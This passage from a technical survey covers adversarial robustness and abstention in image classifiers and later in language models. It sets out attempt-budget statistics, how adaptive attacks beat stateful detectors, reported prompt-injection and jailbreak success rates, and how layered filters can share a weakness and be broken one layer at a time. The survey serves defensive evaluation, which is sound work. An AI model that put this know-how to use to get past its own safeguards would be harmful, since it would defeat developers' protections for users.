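| Default, CIFAR-10 settings | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Default, ImageNet settings | 100 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Tuned, CIFAR-10 settings | 53 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Tuned, ImageNet settings | 41 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Similarity alone therefore could not distinguish attackers' queries from those sent by cameras. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both false alarms and weakness against adaptive attacks to comparing queries one pair at a time.

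Lee and colleagues added a second test, which looks for a pattern over time in the network's output probabilities. An attacker produces such a pattern by choosing each query based on earlier answers, whereas the probabilities for camera frames should not depend on one another in this way. Their detector checks for similar queries first and then for this pattern, and it caught all the attacks without flagging any of the honest sequences.

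It also resisted the adapted attacks, none of which succeeded within 50,000 queries. But this is weak evidence, because Lee and colleagues' versions of two adapted attacks also had a 0% success rate against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues' attacks were probably weaker, and they targeted only the similarity check. The researchers did not try to hide the pattern over time.

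The same has happened with detectors for language models. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that judging similar queries as a group cut the success rates of two automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but that attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

### Networks that adjust themselves in use

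Detectors change which inputs a classifier refuses without changing the network, but a network can also adjust itself to the inputs it receives. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) proposed dent, which, for each batch of 128 images, changes a small part of the network and the amount of blur applied to the images so that the network's answers become more confident. An attacker who has calculated a change to an image using the original network then faces a slightly different network.

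Wang and colleagues reported large gains from dent, including a rise in one adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 59.5% to 82.3% under AutoAttack. The 82.3% figure is probably too high. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 compilation reaches only 75.28%, and AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of other defences whose gradients are hard to follow. Wang and colleagues themselves say that dent forces an attacker to use an out-of-date gradient.

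Dent also offers little protection against repeated attacks. It discards its adjustments after each batch, and the same batch always leads to the same adjustments, so an attacker who can fill a whole batch can resubmit it and get the same wrong answers every time. Because Dent rewards confident predictions without using the correct labels, it can reinforce a mistake as easily as a correct answer.

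### Remembering the training data

Nearest-neighbour classification stores the training examples and gives each new input the class of the closest one. It keeps no record of queries, so it is a fixed classifier.

Let A be the distance from an input to the nearest stored example of its true class, and B the distance to the nearest example of any other class. If an attacker moves the input by ε, A grows by at most ε and B shrinks by at most ε. The answer therefore stays right as long as

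ε < (B − A) / 2

For an image in the training set, A is zero, so the attacker fails if B is more than 2ε. If all training images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, the classifier labels every training image correctly under every permitted change.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

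| Dataset | Smallest gap between a test image and a training image of another class | Smallest gap between training images of different classes | Usual limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

All the gaps in the table are larger than 2ε. The table leaves out a handful of exceptions, such as an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels and another that is little more than noise. The smallest gap on CIFAR-10 is 0.212, or 54 of the 255 brightness steps. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore get every training image right under any change smaller than 27/255, which is more than three times the usual limit.

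Yang and colleagues also proved a more general result. Suppose any two possible inputs of different classes, not just those in a sample, are at least 2r apart, where r is now a distance. Then some classifier labels every input correctly under every change smaller than r. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such datasets, and that the losses from adversarial training come from current methods. But building their classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only a sample.

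### How large must a smooth network be?

Storing CIFAR-10's training set takes 50,000 × 3,072 numbers, or about 154 million. A neural network can reproduce the labels with far fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but its output may then have to change steeply between one image and the next. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 how these two things are related. If a network with p parameters fits n examples of d values each, and fits them so closely that it has memorised some of the random noise in the labels, the steepness of its output is at least of the order of

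√(nd / p)

leaving out logarithmic factors. About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels somehow. A smooth fit needs about n · d, which is as many numbers as the training set itself contains.

For CIFAR-10, the minimum steepness required by the theorem is about ten times as high for a network with 1.5 million parameters as for one with 154 million. The certified radius is |f(x)|/K, where K is the steepness, so if the scores stay the same, a network that is ten times as steep has a certified radius one tenth as large.

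The theorem assumes noisy labels, weights of moderate size, and inputs that spread out through all d dimensions. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, so the real requirement may be well below 154 million parameters. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so a network that is large enough can still be steep. Even a smooth network can get new images wrong.

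### Why new inputs still fail

Separation between classes does not guarantee that a nearest-neighbour classifier is accurate. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 away from all training images of other classes, but the nearest training image of its own class may be further away than the nearest one from another class. The classifier then gets the image wrong even without an attack.

More training data brings the nearest example closer, but very slowly when inputs have many dimensions. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, calculated how many examples are certain to be enough. Suppose that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that some classifier is robust to changes of up to δ. Then a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% for changes of up to δ/2 if the number of training examples is at least

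37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. If δ is half of CIFAR-10's smallest gap, this comes to 37 × 10^3072 images. Real images are much less varied than the formula allows for, so far fewer might do, but it shows how little separation guarantees by itself.

Prach and Lampert also proved that no method can always avoid the problem. In their example, each input has d − 1 large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature also indicates that class. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature alone and be right every time. But an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change, and the classifier then has to use the rule for the large features, which it can learn only one combination at a time.

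With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 features. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them and the classifier can only guess at the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. Any two combinations are well separated, differing by 2 in at least one feature. A nearest-neighbour classifier would be robust on every example it had stored, but its accuracy on nearly all other inputs would be no better than chance.

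Real datasets show a similar but less extreme pattern. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness on new images. Networks built to be robust could fit their training images robustly, so a lack of capacity did not explain their poor results on test images.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is fixed and makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the test set attack drives its r̃ close to 100%. Balcan and colleagues' version refuses inputs far from every stored example, but this only makes such mistakes rarer.

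However, a nearest-neighbour classifier is unusually easy to correct. If somebody supplies the right class for a misclassified image, the classifier can store the image with that class as a new example. It will then correctly classify the image and every altered copy whose distance from it is less than half the distance to the nearest stored example of another class. For any CIFAR-10 test image, that covers changes of up to about 28/255. The attacker can't repeat the attack by altering the image slightly, and honest users who send the same image get a correct answer instead of a refusal.

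Goodfellow recommends asking for correct labels when queries look suspicious, because a record of past queries can be used to tell whether an input has been repeated, but not what its correct label is. However, the correction always comes after the first wrong answer, and a white-box attacker can still find thousands of unrelated mistakes beforehand.

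## What would a failure rate near zero require?

A fixed classifier can withstand unlimited attempts only if it never answers wrongly on any input an attacker can send, because the attacker will eventually find any mistake and can then repeat it. A stochastic classifier must meet this standard on every random draw, since an error with a probability of one in a million still turns up after about a million tries. If attempts are limited, some mistakes are tolerable, and the limit determines how many.

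### Domains small enough to check completely

Developers can rule out every mistake when there are few enough inputs to test them all. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for networks modelled on ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system uses a precomputed table of scores to pick one of five instructions, such as "weak left". The table takes two gigabytes, so engineers replaced it with small neural networks that approximate the scores.

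Jia and Rinard rounded each of a network's five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) to the nearest value in the table. The number of possible inputs is then

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

Their larger network processed all of them in 0.87 seconds. Processing them all is enough to check any rule about which instruction the network must give in each situation. The check is exact because it can run the same program that will fly the aircraft.

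The network disagreed with the table on 1.46% of the entries, or about 12,600 situations. A developer who has listed them all can store the table's instruction for each, so that the system always matches the table. The table's instructions may still be poor. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applied the same rounding to the whole control loop, in which each instruction changes the next input, and found the prototype unsafe.

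There are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-10 images, too many to test one by one, so developers use verifiers, programs that reason about a whole region of inputs at once. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. A typical task in such a competition is to prove, within a time limit, that a network's answer stays the same for every input close to one image. The rules award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for a false one.

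Researchers usually attempt such proofs for small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice by using a seven-layer network. It allows changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement of what to prove. For the aircraft, the table defines the right answer to every input. No formula defines which photographs show a cat, so a verifier can only prove that the classifier's answer stays the same near an already labelled image.

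### Wrong labels and ambiguous pictures

Test-set labels are sometimes wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In those three, five online workers reviewed every flagged example, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. At least 0.15% of the labels were wrong in MNIST, 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and 5.83% in ImageNet. The true rates could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged.

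A complete review of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found about twice as many errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators and had them revise the class definitions as they worked. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

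Correcting labels does not help when the image is unclear. Of the 54 wrong labels that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10, only 18 had a clear replacement, and for 32 the workers who checked them reached no majority. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) collected 511,400 human judgements of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, about 50 for each, partly because the dataset contains many images close to the boundary between two classes. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), people misclassified 6.09% of the test images.

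The best ordinary network gets only 0.5% of these images wrong, so human error overstates how many mistakes are unavoidable. But about 0.5% of the labels are also wrong, so it is hard to tell from the test set whether a better network makes fewer real errors. A classifier that can abstain could refuse the unclear images, but it would have to recognise every one of them to have no reachable mistakes. Refusing them would still not be enough if, as Shafahi and colleagues argue, widely spread classes leave even clear images close to a boundary.

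### A budget of attempts

Suppose that an attacker has N independent attempts, each of which succeeds with probability p, and that the defender will accept a 5% chance of any success. The defender then needs

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, and therefore p ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/N) ≈ 0.0513/N

For 10,000 attempts, p must be at most about 0.000005, or one success in 195,000 attempts.

The defender also has to show that p is this low. If the true rate is p, a test of n independent attempts passes without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the defender can rule out every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The boundary is where

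n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so if a defence is tested n times without a failure, the highest failure rate p still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that p is below 0.000005 therefore takes about 600,000 attempts without a failure.

| Attempts the attacker has | Highest acceptable rate per attempt | Failure-free tests needed |
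|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 |
| 10,000 | 0.00051% | about 584,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0000051% | about 58 million |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a system must survive about 58 times as many test attempts as the attacker will make. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that is about 584,000 test attempts without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed to about 925,000. If the system is tested only 10,000 times and survives them all, its failure rate could still be 0.03%, which would give the same attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

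Label errors make such a test hard to score. If 0.54% of the labels in a set of 584,000 images are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 3,150 times. People could recheck those images by hand, but this check would miss every case where the classifier makes the same mistake as the label.

### Why random tests miss what a search finds

The rule of three assumes that the attacker draws inputs the same way the tester does. A classifier that errs on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass a test with 584,000 random inputs, but an attacker who follows the gradient may find such an error in a few hundred steps. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand samples can measure average-case robustness, but no similar method works for the worst case.

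A search can also work without gradients. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator with 130 adjustable numbers to look for images on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagree. In each round, the search produced 22 images, measured how strongly each network favoured its assigned class, and moved towards the better candidates. Each search ran for at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 images, which is close to the 10,000 attempts above.

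The researchers kept 1,008 of the resulting images and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four networks agreed with people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because when two networks give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The more informative result is that none of the four was consistently the one that agreed. On the same images, 17 other robust networks not used in the search matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

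These images are not small changes to photographs, so high robust accuracy is little evidence that a model will classify them correctly. They show that a search can find many errors outside the epsilon-ball, in pictures that people classify fairly consistently.

### How far image classifiers are from this standard

Even when attacks are confined to the epsilon-ball, current models fail too often to meet a 5% limit on a single attempt. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's compilation has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, so an attacker given a random image succeeds about one time in four. On ImageNet, the best of the four networks that Reznik and colleagues studied had a robust accuracy of 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images at 4/255. Much larger networks trained on web-scale data have beaten earlier ImageNet records by about 11 points, but that would still leave more than a quarter of images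 vulnerable.

More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reaching that level with existing methods would take roughly 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time.

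The ceiling on accuracy is below 100% partly because some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network, whose robust accuracy was 73.71%. They judged 727 of these invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

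Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The benchmark's failure rate is therefore somewhat too high, but about a fifth of the valid images still fooled the network. The sample of people was also small, and its members knew the research.

### Refusals and filters in language models

The most closely watched evidence on abstention now comes from language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and may add filters that block a request or pass it to another model. In both cases the system withholds its normal answer, as an abstaining classifier does.

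As with classifiers, the score must also include harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

Recent language models do much better than abstaining image classifiers, both at accepting harmless inputs and at refusing malicious ones. According to *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the model refused 0.01% of harmless requests and 96.72% of malicious coding requests, up from 83.31% for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Laidlaw and Feizi's image classifiers had to refuse a third or more of ordinary images to get comparable reductions in error.

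Part of the difference comes from easier test cases. Artificial Analysis, for example, began with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, which are the equivalent of ambiguous photographs. On coding tasks that were harmless or could be used for good or harm, Mythos Preview's success rate was 92.75%.

Developers still have to trade fewer missed malicious requests for more refusals of legitimate ones, or the reverse. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Fable 5, the company chose to send requests in high-risk fields to a weaker model instead of refusing them. According to Data Science Dojo, Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, which would be many interruptions if most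 of those users were honest.

Some tests also vary the number of attempts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises tests that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute across 19 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview.

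If attempts were independent, a rate of 18% would grow to over 99% after 25 attempts, and a rate of 0.1% would grow to 9.5% after 100. According to the summary, Mythos Preview's rate is still near zero after 100 attempts. The successes may therefore come from a few weak tasks, with further attempts adding no new ones. Assuming independence would then overestimate the rate for most tasks and underestimate it for the weak ones.

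A failure rate of 0.1% would meet the 5% standard for about 50 independent attempts, but it is nearly 200 times too high for 10,000. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in the developer's own tests of Claude Fable 5, adaptive prompt injections against coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The tests used 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for each attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far closer to the standard.

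An attacker's budget can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost to make a model reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The safeguards that held survived one team's search, and a better search may still break them. Anthropic says that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is extremely difficult but possible.

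### Fewer attempts and human review

A query limit reduces the number of attempts, N, but does not change the success rate per attempt, p. If p is 0.1%, a limit of 50 attempts keeps an attacker's chance of at least one success just below 5%. But an attacker with 20 accounts can make 1,000 attempts, which raises that chance to 63%. An attacker who has already prepared a working input on a copy of the model needs only one query.

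Sending refused inputs to human reviewers prevents refusals from blocking honest users, but it takes a lot of work. If a service receives a million images a day, refuses 1% of them and spends a minute on each review, it would need 167 hours of review a day, or about 21 full-time people. At the 45% refusal rate of Laidlaw and Feizi's most cautious network, it would need 7,500 hours a day.

Reviewers who see only refused inputs never see the classifier's confident wrong answers, which are the mistakes that matter most. It may be better for them to check a random sample of accepted answers too. If they check 1% and correct any mistakes they find, an attacker who keeps repeating one mistake gets about 100 wrong answers on average before being caught, but an attacker who needs only one has a 99% chance of escaping the check.

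### Correct labels and models that change

To stop a mistake from recurring, the defender has to learn the right answer and change the classifier. Both Goodfellow's proposal to request labels during use and the guarantees of Blanchard and colleagues depend on those answers being correct. If a service stores a wrong correction, it will keep making that mistake. But suspicious inputs are often the ones people find hardest to label. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study of difficult ImageNet images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. In about half the cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

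The faster attackers can search, the more often the developer must change the model. Suppose that each query has a 0.1% chance of revealing a mistake, a user may send 50 queries a day, and the developer replaces the model every week. The user then has a 30% chance of finding a mistake before each replacement. If each new model has different mistakes, the user can exploit any one mistake for at most a week, but will almost certainly find several over a year. Regular changes therefore reduce repeated failures much more than they reduce the chance of a first one.

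Changing the model also conflicts with testing it. A run of 584,000 attempts without a failure is evidence only about the version tested, so a developer who updates the model weekly has to repeat the test weekly. Goodfellow notes that developers can test a frozen model thoroughly but cannot yet establish in advance that continued training will keep producing reliable updates. New versions can also do worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

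### Layers that fail together

Defenders often combine several imperfect defences, for example a filter on requests, a model trained to refuse and a filter on answers. If each lets through 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, the combination lets through

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million, which is below the limit for 10,000 attempts.

Now suppose the layers share a weakness that lets 0.1% of attacks past all three. Each layer still lets through 1% of attacks in total, and its remaining failures are independent of the other layers'.

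| | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that pass any one layer | 1% | 1% |
| Attacks that pass all three | 0.0001% | about 0.1% |
| Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts | 1% | over 99.99% |

The shared weakness accounts for only a tenth of each layer's failures, but it makes the combined failure rate about 1,000 times higher. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the weakness, because the results would be the same in both columns.

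The study by Bartoldson and colleagues provides a real example if we treat a person as a second check on the network. People get about 6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrong, and the attack fooled the network on 26.3%. If these errors were independent, 1.6% of attacked images would fool both. But people in the study misclassified about 36% of the images that had fooled the network, although the attack did not target people, so the real figure was 9.5%, six times as high. Automatic layers can share even more of their failures. In the transfer tests on purification defences, images made to fool one purifier fooled other defences 80.4% of the time on average.

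An attacker who learns which layer stopped each attempt can succeed in fewer attempts than these rates imply. If they can get past one layer and keep that part of the input unchanged while working on the next, three independent layers that each fail 1% of the time take about 300 attempts on average to break, instead of a million. Defenders can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer stopped the attempt.

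Goodfellow expects a successful defence to need several components together, including abstention, query limits and a changing model, and warns that adding only one may bring no measurable benefit. A developer therefore has to test the whole combination. About 300 attempts without a failure can show that a single layer's failure rate is below 1%, but testing three layers separately with 300 attempts each would not show whether they share a weakness. Showing that the combined system meets the limit for 10,000 attempts still takes about 584,000 attempts against all the layers together, and those attempts have to resemble what an attacker searching for weaknesses would send.
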